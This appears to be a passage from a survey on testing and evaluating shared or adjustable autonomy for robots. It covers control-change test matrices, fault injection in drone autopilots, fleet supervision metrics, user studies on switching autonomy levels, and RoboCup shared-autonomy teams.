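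A developer can also insert a task into a running agent, as users of The Boss did with simulated pilots. Scerri and Reed report that this was particularly useful in testing, which is plausible because a tester can start the last task of a mission without flying the whole mission first. However, their evidence is a single sentence about early evaluations, which does not give the number of testers, the faults they found or a comparison with another method.

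A developer can pause one player to test how its teammates respond. If the robot nearest the ball stops but keeps sending messages that it is heading there, its teammates may leave the ball to it indefinitely. If its messages stop as well, the teammates should soon send another player. The developer should test both cases, because a robot with a jammed leg may keep sending messages, while one whose program has crashed sends none.

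A person never steers exactly the same path twice, so the developer can record the joystick commands and replay them in a simulator to repeat the test. Tests of teleoperation need such recordings anyway. Timperley and colleagues identified 212 ArduPilot bugs that a single type of remote command or a planned mission could trigger, and 47 of these required the continuous signals of a hand-held radio controller. A program that sends only separate commands, such as "arm" or "land", would miss those 47.

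### Ninety-six changes of control

The soccer robot described earlier has four levels of autonomy: teleoperation, waypoint control, an assigned role and full autonomy. It can change from any level to any other, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 changes. When it changes, the robot may be walking, kicking, fallen or serving a penalty, and the operator's link may be up or down. That makes 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 cases.

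The link is down in 48 of the cases. If the designer has chosen full autonomy as the fallback, only the three changes that end in full autonomy should go through (3 × 4 = 12 cases). In the other 36, the robot should reject the requested level and keep playing by itself, so it does not wait for an operator who cannot reach it.

The developer should begin with the cases that could do the most damage or that are likely to occur most often.

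| Change | Robot and link | What could go wrong | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation to full autonomy | Walking, link down | The robot keeps walking at the last joystick speed | The joystick command expires and the robot's own software takes over |
| Full autonomy to teleoperation | Walking, link up | The robot stops abruptly because the stick is at rest, or walks into another robot | The speed changes gradually and the collision check stays on |
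| Full autonomy to teleoperation | Kicking, link up | The legs obey the stick while the robot is standing on one foot | The robot finishes the kick and regains its balance first |
| Waypoint control to full autonomy | Fallen, link up | The robot gets up and walks to an old destination | The robot discards the destination and updates its world model |
| Full autonomy to waypoint control | Penalised, link up | A click sends the robot back into play | The robot stays still until the penalty ends |

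Some conditions must hold in all 96 cases, and a program can check them throughout each simulated run:

- Only one party commands each group of joints at any time.
- The commanded walking speed never jumps by more than the designer's limit.
- The robot never carries out an expired command.
- The emergency stop works before, during and after the change.
- The robot records the correct controller, and the operator's screen shows it whenever the link is up.
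- The robot completes or refuses the change within a set time.

Without the time limit, a robot could pass by standing still and ignoring every request.

One run per case is not enough, because the result can depend on exactly when control changes. Suppose a kick lasts one second and the robot falls only if control changes during a particular tenth of a second. A test that changes control at a random moment in the kick has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and 20 such tests have an 88 per cent chance. Twenty tests spaced evenly through the kick are certain to reveal it, because they are 0.05 seconds apart. If each run lasts ten seconds, 20 runs of all 96 cases take 5 hours and 20 minutes, or 32 minutes at ten times normal speed.

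The 96 cases do not include requests for the current level, the kind of repeated command that exposed the copter's arming bug. Including them adds 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases. The developer should also test some longer sequences, such as taking control, releasing it and taking it again before the robot has finished responding.

Testers have time to run only some cases on a real robot, and a short run of successes is weak evidence that the robot is reliable. After 20 successes in 20 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive successes. The real robot is therefore most useful for checking balance and timing in cases that have already passed in simulation.

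### Making parts fail on purpose

Cutting the link during a test is a form of fault injection, in which a tester deliberately makes part of a system fail. It is hard to choose what should fail and when. If a drone reads seven sensors 1,000 times a second, there are more than 100,000 combinations of which sensors fail and when for every second of flight.

Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, focused on the moments when a drone changes its operating mode, for example from take-off to flying between waypoints. They reasoned that developers often assume the drone is in a particular mode when they write code for handling a failure. ArduPilot, for instance, responded to a failure of the motion sensors by flying home using GPS. That was safe at normal heights, but GPS was too imprecise near the ground. A drone that was about to land crashed, when finishing the landing would have been safer.

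The landing took less than four seconds of an 80-second flight. Taylor and colleagues' program, Avis, found the bug in an hour. They estimated that random fault injection would need nearly ten hours for a 98 per cent chance of finding it.

The researchers gave Avis and three other methods two hours for each of two test flights, on both ArduPilot and another autopilot, PX4. Avis found 165 unsafe cases, and random injection found 5. A machine-learning method found 2, and a version of it that the researchers had improved with Avis's search order found 70. One bug can cause many unsafe cases, so the number of separate bugs is a fairer comparison. Avis found ten previously unknown bugs, and the improved method found four of them. Avis also found all five known bugs that the researchers had put back into the code, while the improved method found two.

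The simulated flights had no bad weather, and the failed sensors stopped sending readings. Software may find it harder to handle a sensor that keeps sending believable but wrong readings. Even so, the results are a good reason to test failures around changes of control. In Taylor and colleagues' review of 215 reported autopilot bugs, mishandled sensor failures made up 20 per cent of all the bugs but 40 per cent of those that caused crashes.

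For a soccer robot, a tester could freeze the camera picture, delay the joint readings or drop teammates' messages just before, during and after each change of control. The test should record when the fault occurs relative to the change, as Avis does, so that the developer can repeat the failure even if the robot reaches that point slightly earlier or later in the next run.

### How many matches are enough

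A team may also want to know whether a new version of its software wins more often. Suppose the old version wins 50 per cent of its matches against a standard opponent and the new one wins 60 per cent. The number of matches each version must play to show the difference reliably is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

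Testing the two versions takes 770 matches in total. At half an hour each, that is 385 hours on the field, not counting repairs. If the new version wins only 55 per cent of its matches, the total rises to about 3,120, because halving the difference in win rate roughly quadruples the number of matches needed. Real matches alone therefore cannot show whether a small change has helped.

In simulation, ten computers playing 20-minute matches at normal speed would finish 770 matches in about 26 hours. The results would show which version is better in the simulator, but an advantage that depends on sharp turns might disappear on a real field.

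In real matches, developers can learn more by counting frequent events, such as falls, failed kicks and lost balls. If the robots fall 30 times over several matches with the old version and 10 times over the same number of matches with the new one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developers should first check that one damaged robot did not cause most of the falls, because repeated falls with the same cause are not independent evidence.

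## Measuring whether the human and the robots work well together

Developers can count falls and wins to see whether a robot team has improved. To find out whether the operator helps, they also need to compare the adjustable system with the two simplest alternatives, which are full autonomy and remote control of the same robots. If the adjustable system does better than remote control but no better than full autonomy, the operator may be contributing nothing. The team may not need the software that shares control if the system beats only full autonomy.

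The tasks, the robots and their speed limits should be the same for every system being compared. It also helps if each person tries every system (a within-subjects design), because people differ widely in skill. But people also improve with practice, so if everyone uses remote control first and the adjustable system last, practice will inflate the adjustable system's results.

To limit this problem, the developer can train everyone to a set standard before the trial, so that most of the learning is over, and can vary the order in which participants use the systems. Three systems can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the number of participants should be a multiple of six to use each order equally often.

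### What to record

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The share of attempts that reach the goal | A few attempts say little about reliability |
| Time | How long each attempt takes | Leaving out failed attempts flatters a fast but unreliable system |
| Interventions | How often the operator takes over or gives a command, and for how long | A low number can mean a capable robot or an inattentive operator |
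| Workload | How demanding the operator found the job | People use rating scales differently |

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after each attempt. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The simplest version averages the six ratings, often on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a heavier load. Researchers can also measure workload by giving the operator a second task, such as arithmetic, to do while running the robot, and scoring how well the operator does it.

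### How many robots one person can serve

Workload limits how many robots an operator can manage. Fan-out, the number that one person can keep working at once, depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the share of the operator's attention that one robot uses its "robot attention demand". A robot goes through a cycle of NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it, so its demand is

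RAD = IT/(NT + IT)

The operator has no time to spare once the robots' demands add up to 1. For identical robots, this gives

fan-out = 1/RAD = (NT + IT)/IT

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the fan-out is (60 + 15)/15 = 5 robots. After helping one robot, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns just as the first robot needs help again.

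This leaves no time for switching attention. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to find the next robot on the screen and understand its situation while that robot is still working. The cycle still lasts 75 seconds, but each robot now takes 20 seconds of the operator's time. The fan-out falls to 75/20 = 3.75, so the operator can keep only three robots working without idle time. With a fourth, a full round would take 80 seconds, and each robot would be idle for 5 seconds per round.

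Designers use such estimates to choose a fleet's size. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, took its times from three pilot studies, in which each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, steering one by hand took 38, and replanning a route took 51. Launches made up half of the interactions, so these figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

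### When several robots need help at once

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time, but two soccer robots can lose the ball at the same moment. Suppose the neglect and interaction times still average 60 and 15 seconds but vary at random, with many short times and a few long ones. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes exponential distributions, then gives an average wait per request of about 19 seconds for five robots and about 7 seconds for three. The five robots together do only as much work as four that never wait. The operator is still idle a fifth of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

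*Reverse to Advance* (2026) used trials with one robot to estimate that ten robots practising the same task would need between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of one person's time, depending on the task. By the same calculation, one person could help more than 100 robots on the easiest task. But the paper warns that these figures are averages, which do not limit how many robots ask for help at the same time or how long they wait.

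Tests with people give lower numbers. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) writes the equation in terms of activity time and interaction time. In their tests with simulated search robots, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Olsen and Wood expected that limit to depend heavily on the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), a simulated search-and-rescue study, fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not. These two figures are based on how much attention people gave the robot, so they are also predictions of how many robots a person could manage.

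The times depend on the operator. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with 80 people in all. In one, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums. When the robot followed waypoints and had no alarm, the operators took longer to notice that it had stopped than when they steered it themselves. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. The waypoint robot's longer neglect time would be a gain under the formula, but part of that gain is lost if the robot stands still unnoticed.

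In another experiment, 23 people each ran three robots, and the researchers predicted their results from each robot's neglect and interaction times. In the most complex mazes, people with two or three teleoperated robots did better than predicted. They had switched from serving the robots in turn to spreading them out and guiding whichever was nearest to a new goal. A fan-out measured with one strategy may therefore be wrong once the operator finds a better one.

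The time a person spends directing robots also need not grow with their number if one order can go to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that sending one command to many robots spreads the interaction time across them. This saves time only if people use the command. When Goodrich and colleagues let 11 people move a whole team of three robots with one order, very few used it if the robots stopped on arrival. More used it when the robots then chose their next action themselves.

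### Assigning a few supervisors to many learning robots

When several robots are waiting, somebody has to decide which gets help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this for fleets in which every robot runs the same learned policy and a few people correct it. The corrections become training data, so helping one robot can improve them all. Their software assigns supervisors in five steps:

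1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. It keeps each supervisor with their current robot for a minimum time, so that they do not hop between robots.
3. After that time, it leaves them there if the robot still has a high priority.
4. It sends each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that has no help.
5. It sends nobody to a robot that scores zero, even if a supervisor is free.

The rule that did best sends supervisors first to robots that can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to those most at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the software leaves stuck robots idle and has supervisors demonstrate the task on others, because a robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again.

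Hoque and colleagues score each rule by its return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward/(1 + total human time)

Here N is the number of robots, M is the number of supervisors, and the 1 avoids division by zero. In the experiments, the reward was one point per completed task. If two rules lead to the same number of completed tasks, but one uses half as much human time, that rule scores about twice as high.

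The researchers simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on two walking tasks and one that involved turning a cube in a robotic hand. The best rule's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. However, the simulated supervisors were trained programs that always understood the situation and moved between robots instantly, so the results leave out delays like the 5-second switch that cut fan-out from five to three in the earlier example.

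In a test with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping over the internet, the same rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a robot's uncertainty is a poorer guide to when it needs help if it learns from real people. If a block can go equally well around either side, people will sometimes choose left and sometimes right. A robot that learns from them becomes uncertain about which way to go, even though it doesn't need help.

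### Letting the operator switch

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues at the University of Birmingham tested whether people make good use of a robot whose level of autonomy they can change. Participants drove a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back, seeing only its camera picture and a map. They did this once with a joystick, once by clicking on destinations that the robot drove to by itself, and once with a button that switched between the two.

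The researchers made the robot's own navigation worse in one part of the maze and the operator's driving worse in another. They added noise to the robot's laser readings in the first part. In the second, they showed the operator cards with pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether the shapes matched. Participants had to put the cards ahead of driving because people in pilot tests had ignored the cards or guessed.

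Participants first had to complete a training course three times without a collision. The order of the systems varied. Of the 24 participants, 23 produced usable data.

| Average result | Joystick only | Map clicks only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 453.9 s | 490.0 s | 419.2 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

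Switching was only 16 seconds, or about 4 per cent, faster than the joystick, but it avoided most of the collisions. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the card task at the same time. Map clicks were the easiest to use but the slowest, so a developer who looked only at workload would have picked the wrong system.

The experiment favoured switching control, because whenever the operator or the robot was in trouble, the other could cope. It does not show what happens when the laser fails while the operator is distracted. It also had no fully autonomous condition, since a person chose the destinations throughout.

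People used the button very differently. *Flexible Robotic Control* (Chiou, 2017) describes one operator who switched 37 times, briefly taking the joystick wherever the robot seemed to be driving badly, such as at sharp corners.

### Letting the software switch as well

A distracted operator may forget to hand over control. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) therefore added software that could also change the level of autonomy. The software compared the robot's progress towards its goal with the speed a good route planner would predict. If the robot fell too far behind, the software switched to the other level and announced the change with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen.

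They tested it in the same simulated maze and then with a real robot in a university building, where operators searched offices for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims.

| Average time | Simulated maze, 16 people | Real building, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | Not compared | 366 s |
| Operator switches | 419 s | 328 s |
| Operator or software switches | 374 s | 350 s |
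| Only the software switches | 392 s | Not tested |

In the maze, the new software seemed to be 45 seconds faster than operator switching, and it reduced workload. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may explain part of the improvement. All 16 people had taken part in the first experiment, and their times for operator switching came from that visit, seven months earlier, so they were more practised when they used the new system.

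The comparison in the real building was fairer because the 12 participants each used all three systems, in varied orders. Operator switching was again significantly faster than the joystick alone. The mixed version was on average 22 seconds slower than operator switching, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 31 people if a person's times with the two systems were unrelated, and fewer if people who were fast with one system were also fast with the other.

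Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. The software was designed on the assumption that whoever was driving would stay close to the planned route. It could therefore mistake an operator's detour to explore for failure and take control away. Runs in which the software switched control more often also took longer. This fits their explanation, but the slow runs could instead have caused the extra switches, since a slow run gives the software more reasons to switch.

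### An assembly team with four ways of sharing the work

*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) compared more of the range from full autonomy to teleoperation. Three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot watched, one held the connectors still and one inserted the beams. The robots worked without an operator, under teleoperation, or in one of two shared arrangements. In the first, the operator helped only when asked and did another task between requests. In the second, the operator watched throughout and could also step in unasked.

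The researchers had hoped to test newcomers, but after 14 hours of training they were still three times slower than experts, so two project members took their place. The two members completed 48 trials each in random order, and the robots did another 24 alone. Each trial covered one side of the frame.

Teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds on average, depending on the user, while the other arrangements took 437 to 492. Teleoperation succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the robots alone. If the sides succeed or fail independently, a complete frame would succeed about 85 per cent of the time under teleoperation and 32 per cent without help. The shared arrangements were about as fast as full autonomy, generally more reliable, and involved about half the workload of teleoperation. The times leave out failed attempts, so they overstate how quickly an unreliable team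 would finish a frame.

The evidence for reliability is weaker than it looks. The success rates correspond to 23 and 18 successes in 24 attempts each, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both arrangements were equally reliable. For one user, waiting for requests brought no more successes than full autonomy. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite this assembly study for the claim that letting the operator interrupt slows the work, but the slowdown appeared in one user's average times and was not statistically significant.

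One of the two users found being on call undemanding, while the other found it frustrating. Sellner and colleagues think that a skilled operator may be interrupted more often, because their software requested help when it predicted that the person would do better than the robot. The software also did not track whether the operator was already busy, so several robots could end up waiting for the same person.

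### Robots that act without being told

In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) let the robot change its own level of autonomy and even refuse orders. Ten students with no experience of robots acted as a team exploring a planet. They "measured rocks" by solving multiplication problems, and had to direct a simulated robot to a place where it could transmit the results. Each run lasted four minutes.

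In one condition, the robot only followed orders. In the other, its own goals became more urgent over time. After 150 seconds it began looking for a transmission point by itself, and after 195 seconds it started the transmission. It announced these changes and refused any order that conflicted with them, explaining why.

Students transmitted their results in an average of 2.6 of three runs with the more autonomous robot, compared with 0.8 with the less autonomous one. They also gave fewer commands, 54.4 instead of 79.9, but did not measure more rocks. Nine of the ten students gave an order that the more autonomous robot refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot. Its refusals always served the mission, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to a robot that refused a good order.

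A simulated experiment on teamwork gave a less favourable result. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2015), in *RT4T*, went back to their block-collecting game and paired each of 24 students with a software partner. Neither could see the other, and the partner reported only when it had finished a task. Its autonomy rose in four steps:

| Level | What the partner did by itself |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the student made every decision and started every action |
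| 2 | Carried out most actions |
| 3 | Also chose which room to search |
| 4 | Also decided when to look for a block and when to deliver one |

As autonomy rose, students gave fewer commands and found the partner less demanding, but they found it harder to tell what the partner was doing and what it would do next. At level 4, the student and the partner more often carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the partner more often blocked the student's way into a room. Sixty-three per cent of the students thought their team did best at level 3, and 17 per cent chose level 4.

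Average completion times were also shortest below level 4, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83 per cent of the students were fastest at a level other than 4. This is weak support, because 75 per cent would be expected if the level made no difference. The experiment's evidence that autonomy can make a partner harder to work with is stronger than its evidence that autonomy slows a team. The experiment also had no condition in which a fully autonomous partner reported what it was carrying, so it did not test whether such reports would help.

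### Sharing control with a learned policy

Recent experiments have applied the same comparison to robots that run learned policies. *SAPS* (2026) used one large pretrained network. In simulation, fourteen people tried teleoperation and three ways of combining their commands with those of the network. The time column includes only successful attempts.

| Method | Success in simulation | Average time |
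|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 13.3 s |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 23.2 s |
| Blending | 44.0% | 17.8 s |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 21.4 s |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 20.3 s |

Cosine is named after a common measure of how closely two directions agree. People succeeded far more often with Cosine than alone, although the network by itself nearly always failed. A policy that fails unsupervised can therefore still be worth keeping as a partner. How the commands were combined also mattered, since blending was faster than teleoperation but no more successful.

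The favourite method differed between simulation and a real robot. In simulation, Cosine was the only method that people ranked significantly above teleoperation. On the real robot, only takeover ranked significantly above teleoperation. Six of the 13 participants ranked takeover first, and none ranked teleoperation first.

A developer can also keep the levels of autonomy the same and change what the operator sees. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, added indicators of radiation, laser noise and signs of people to the display of a simulated rescue robot. With the indicators, the 14 participants included in the analysis reported less workload and switched levels sooner when something changed, but they did not find significantly more victims or complete the route more often.

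The indicators came with a warning sound, which may account for much of the faster switching. Ruan and colleagues also tested twelve measures without correcting for the number of tests. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46 per cent. They left out a participant who had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used the autonomous mode, so the results describe only people willing to use both levels.

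### Where the results agree and clash

The most consistent result is that sharing control is less work than steering. It appears in the Birmingham and assembly experiments and in two newer ones with quite different robots. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people rated the workload of drilling at 61.7 out of 100 under teleoperation and 32.9 with a semi-autonomous robot. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), workload fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale when people guided a swarm through a helper robot. The size of the effect is less certain, because participants can usually tell which system is new and may rate it more favorably.

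More autonomy improved the result for the planetary explorers, but not clearly for the block collectors. One likely reason is that the planetary robot did a separate job and announced its plans, while the block collectors' partner silently chose from the same blocks as the student. A soccer robot that shares a field with an operator's robot is more like the block collectors' partner, so it should show which ball or position it is going for.

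The studies also disagree about who should start a transfer of control. Software that could switch autonomy levels seemed helpful in the Birmingham maze but lost its advantage in a real building, and the two assembly experts reacted differently to requests for help. Operator switching outperformed joystick control in both Birmingham settings, so a developer has good reason to start with it and add automatic switching only if that does better in its own trial.

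Most of the participants were students, and many of those at Birmingham had experience with video games. They may learn to use a joystick faster than a typical rescue worker, but they lack the rescue worker's knowledge of the job. The experts in the assembly experiment had helped to build the system, so they probably knew it better than ordinary users would. The newcomers in that experiment progressed slowly, which suggests that a difficult system can look worse after an hour of training than it would after months of use.

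Operators may also react much more slowly after watching a reliable robot for three hours. The Birmingham runs lasted about seven minutes and the planetary runs four, and both kept operators busy almost all the time, so they couldn't show this effect of experience. A developer can detect it only by running some trials long enough for people to get bored.

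## Robot soccer teams with a human operator

Robot soccer gives an operator little time to think, because an order that was right when the operator clicked may be wrong by the time the robot has walked two metres. In an experiment published by O'Keeffe and colleagues in 2016, novices faced this problem with three robots each. At the 2024 RoboCup competition, nine teams faced it in a contest where each side had two robots, only one of which had an operator.

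### One novice, three robots

O'Keeffe and colleagues recruited eight novices aged 19 to 26. Each practised for five minutes with one robot, then played two ten-minute games, directing three robots against three autonomous ones. Neither side had a goalkeeper. The opponents ran the software that RoboEireann, the Maynooth University team, had used at RoboCup 2015.

The players gave "move to" and "kick to" orders by clicking on a map of the field. In one game, a robot without an order stood still. In the other, an allocation authority returned it to its autonomous software, and a panel beside the map showed who controlled each robot. The researchers alternated which scheme came first.

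The allocation authority was a separate piece of software with two states:

| Who has control | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The player gives a valid order | Control passes to the player, and the software saves the context of the order |
| Player | The player gives a new order | The new order replaces the old one |
| Player | The context changes | The software cancels the order, and control passes to the robot |

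The context is the situation when the player gave the order. It includes the robot's own state and its world model, and in this experiment it depended mostly on where the ball was and whether the robot could see it. Suppose a player sends a robot to the left wing while a teammate is nearer the ball. Four seconds later, an opponent kicks the ball, and the robot heading for the wing is now the nearest to it. The allocation authority cancels the order and the robot goes for the ball. Under the other scheme, the robot would continue to the wing and wait there.

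| Result over eight games | Robots wait for orders | Allocation authority |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws, losses | 2, 0, 6 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Goals for and against | 6 and 20 | 11 and 13 |
| Average possession | 35% | 53.5% |
| Average territory | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Orders per minute | 6.1 | 4.8 |

A team had possession when one of its robots was clearly the closest to the ball and within a metre of it. Territory was the share of time the ball spent in the opponents' half. With the allocation authority, players reported 10 per cent less mental demand, 11 per cent less time pressure and 14 per cent less frustration on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The researchers had thought losing control to the software might irritate players.

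Players sometimes disagreed with the software. When the context changed just after an order, the software cancelled the order at once, and some players gave it again. O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest that the allocation authority should let an order stand when a player repeats it.

The rule could also cancel orders unnecessarily. Suppose the robot on its way to the wing is 2.1 m from the ball, its teammate is 2.0 m away, and the robot's estimates of these distances vary by 20 cm from moment to moment. The robot may then seem to be nearest several times a second, although nothing on the field has changed. A designer could prevent this by having the software cancel the order only when the robot is nearer by half a metre, or has stayed nearer for half a second.

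### Whether the players helped

O'Keeffe and colleagues report no significance tests, but some of their results are simple enough to check. All eight players had more possession with the allocation authority. If it made no difference, possession would rise for all eight or fall for all eight less than 1 per cent of the time. The evidence for an effect on territory and goals is much weaker. Five of the eight players gained territory, which is close to what chance would produce. Five also improved their goal difference, while two did worse and one stayed the same. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45 per cent of the time.

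One of the two players who did worse with the allocation authority lost 1–3, after winning 2–1 under the waiting scheme by defending and taking long shots. The other winner under the waiting scheme had used the same strategy and won 2–1 again with the allocation authority, so there is no clear sign that the allocation authority makes this strategy less effective.

Part of the gain in possession also comes from how the comparison was set up. At 6.1 orders a minute for three robots, each robot received an order about every 30 seconds. A robot that finished its order in ten seconds then stood still for twenty, while its opponents kept chasing the ball. Almost any software that sent idle robots after the ball would have raised possession.

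The researchers report no games in which the players' robots were fully autonomous, so the experiment cannot show whether the players helped. But the researchers built both teams' autonomous behaviour on RoboEireann's software, which allows a rough comparison. If the two versions were equally good, a team without a human player would on average keep the ball in the opponents' half 50 per cent of the time and have no more than 50 per cent of the possession. The players' teams had slightly more than 50 per cent of the possession, but they kept the ball in the opponents' half less than 50 per cent of the time, and they scored 11 goals and conceded 13. The robots may therefore have done just as well without the players' orders.

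Unlike the old scheme, the new one both gave idle robots something to do and cancelled outdated orders. O'Keeffe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a simpler scheme that returns control only when the robot has completed its order. They expect theirs to do better, but the results would look much the same if cancelling orders made no difference.

The paper's abstract could mislead readers about what the players compared. It reports gains in possession and territory over "traded control", but the scheme that did worse was coordinated control, under which control never passed to the robot's autonomous software. The better scheme added trading. O'Keeffe and colleagues also do not say whether the games used physical or simulated robots. With physical robots, falls and errors in locating the ball would have affected both schemes, and would probably have led to more cancelled orders.

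### The rules of the Shared Autonomy Challenge

In 2024, RoboCup's Standard Platform League held a side contest called the Shared Autonomy Challenge. According to RoboCup's *Call for Applications for Participation 2024*, its purpose was to explore how humans and robots can cooperate in soccer. Each team had two NAO robots, one autonomous and one with a human operator. RoboCup (2025) later reprinted the rules with the next year's changes marked:

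- The operator sat with their back to the field, close enough to hear the referee's whistle. They could use only information from their robot and from the league's game software, and the referee penalised the robot if they turned to look.
- The operated robot could not score goals when attacking or keep goal when defending.
- The operated robot had to carry out some kind of command. A team could not enter two autonomous robots, or use the operator only to correct what the robot perceived.
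- Each team attacked once per match, for 90 seconds or until it scored. The defenders could not score goals.
- A goal earned two points. A pass earned one if the ball travelled more than a metre and the teammate touched it before an opponent kicked or dribbled it. Both sides could earn points for passes.

The rules let teams choose their own consoles and did not guarantee a good wireless network. A team could stream camera images and risk delays, or send only the robot's estimates of where things were, in which case any errors in those estimates would also appear in what the operator saw.

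Because a goal ended the attack, the scoring favoured passing. A team that completes a pass every 15 seconds earns six points in 90 seconds. If it scores a goal after 30 seconds, it earns only four, two from passes and two from the goal. Such a team does best to keep passing and shoot only in the last few seconds.

### Playing with only the robot's view

An experiment at the University of Edinburgh gives some idea of how much facing away from the field handicaps an operator. For *Evaluating the Effects of Limited Perception on Interactive Decisions*, Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy had 30 people operate a NAO goalkeeper against an autonomous striker. Each person faced five penalties with a full view of the field, then five with only the robot's camera picture and a map of the two robots' estimated positions.

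They conceded 71 of 150 penalties with the full view and 90 of 150 with the restricted one. With the restricted view, goalkeepers moved towards the edges of the goal less often, and many operators spent more time giving no command. Everyone had the full view first, so practice should have helped them with the restricted view, and the true effect of the restriction may be larger.

Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy tested whether more than a quarter of the operators did worse (p = 0.03). A more direct test, which compares each person's two scores, gives a p-value below 0.01 when calculated from the average difference and spread they report.

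The restricted view mattered less in an easier task, where 20 people steered a robot to whichever of two targets an autonomous robot was not heading for. With it, they were about 11 per cent slower on average, but they collided with the other robot in only two of 100 attempts, compared with four with the full view. An operator in the challenge had to do both kinds of task, because walking to an open space is like the easier one and intercepting a pass requires judging what an opponent is about to do.

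### Debugging tools as operator consoles

Several teams built their operator consoles from debugging tools, because an operator facing away from the field has the same needs as a developer debugging a robot. Both need to see the robot's camera picture and world model and to send it commands.

Bembelbots' *Shared Autonomy Challenge Approach* (2024) describes the simplest conversion, which adapted the team's debugging program, bembelDbug. The program already had a live camera view, a view of the world model, and controls for a keyboard or gamepad. The team improved the keyboard controls and made the program work better on a poor network. The operator told the robot to move, turn or shoot, which gave fine control but, as Bembelbots note, required skill. The operated robot coordinated with its teammate only through its usual team messages.

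The HULKs similarly extended their own tool, twix, with support for a game controller and a way to override the robot's path planning (HULKs, *Shared Autonomy Challenge*, 2024). The team also trained its members to play by looking through the robot's camera.

rUNSWift used an existing tool called Webnao, which showed the robot's estimated position and about 20 camera pictures a second. According to rUNSWift's *Human-Robot Interaction Interface in RoboCup SPL*, the robot was to play autonomously in routine phases, with the operator stepping in at critical moments. The team's control script sends a stop command when the operator closes it, but over a type of connection that does not guarantee delivery. If that one message is lost, the robot needs its own time limit to stop.

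The R-ZWEI Kickers built a new console that ran in a web browser. The operator could steer the robot, choose a prepared behaviour, or control some actions and leave others to the robot (Müller, Krämer and colleagues, 2024, *RoboCup 2024 Standard Platform League (SPL) Technical Challenge*). The console did not yet show sensor data, which a debugging tool would have displayed from the start, so the operator also had to watch B-Human's SimRobot. The team could use SimRobot because their own code came from B-Human's 2021 release.

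Naova's operator used a gamepad. In Naova's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Technical Challenges Slides*, kicking and standing up are continuous modes, and the operator has to press a button to return to walking. If the operator forgets to do this and pushes the stick, the robot may stay still or kick again. The autonomous teammate followed fixed rules, such as staying about two metres from the ball when the operated robot was near it.

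Debugging tools have a drawback as operator consoles because they are designed for developers who have time to study the display. In a 90-second attack, the operator has to find the ball, an open space and a teammate within a few seconds. A tool that shows every variable can be excellent for explaining a mistake afterwards, but the operator may not be able to read it quickly enough to prevent the mistake.

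### Destinations instead of steering

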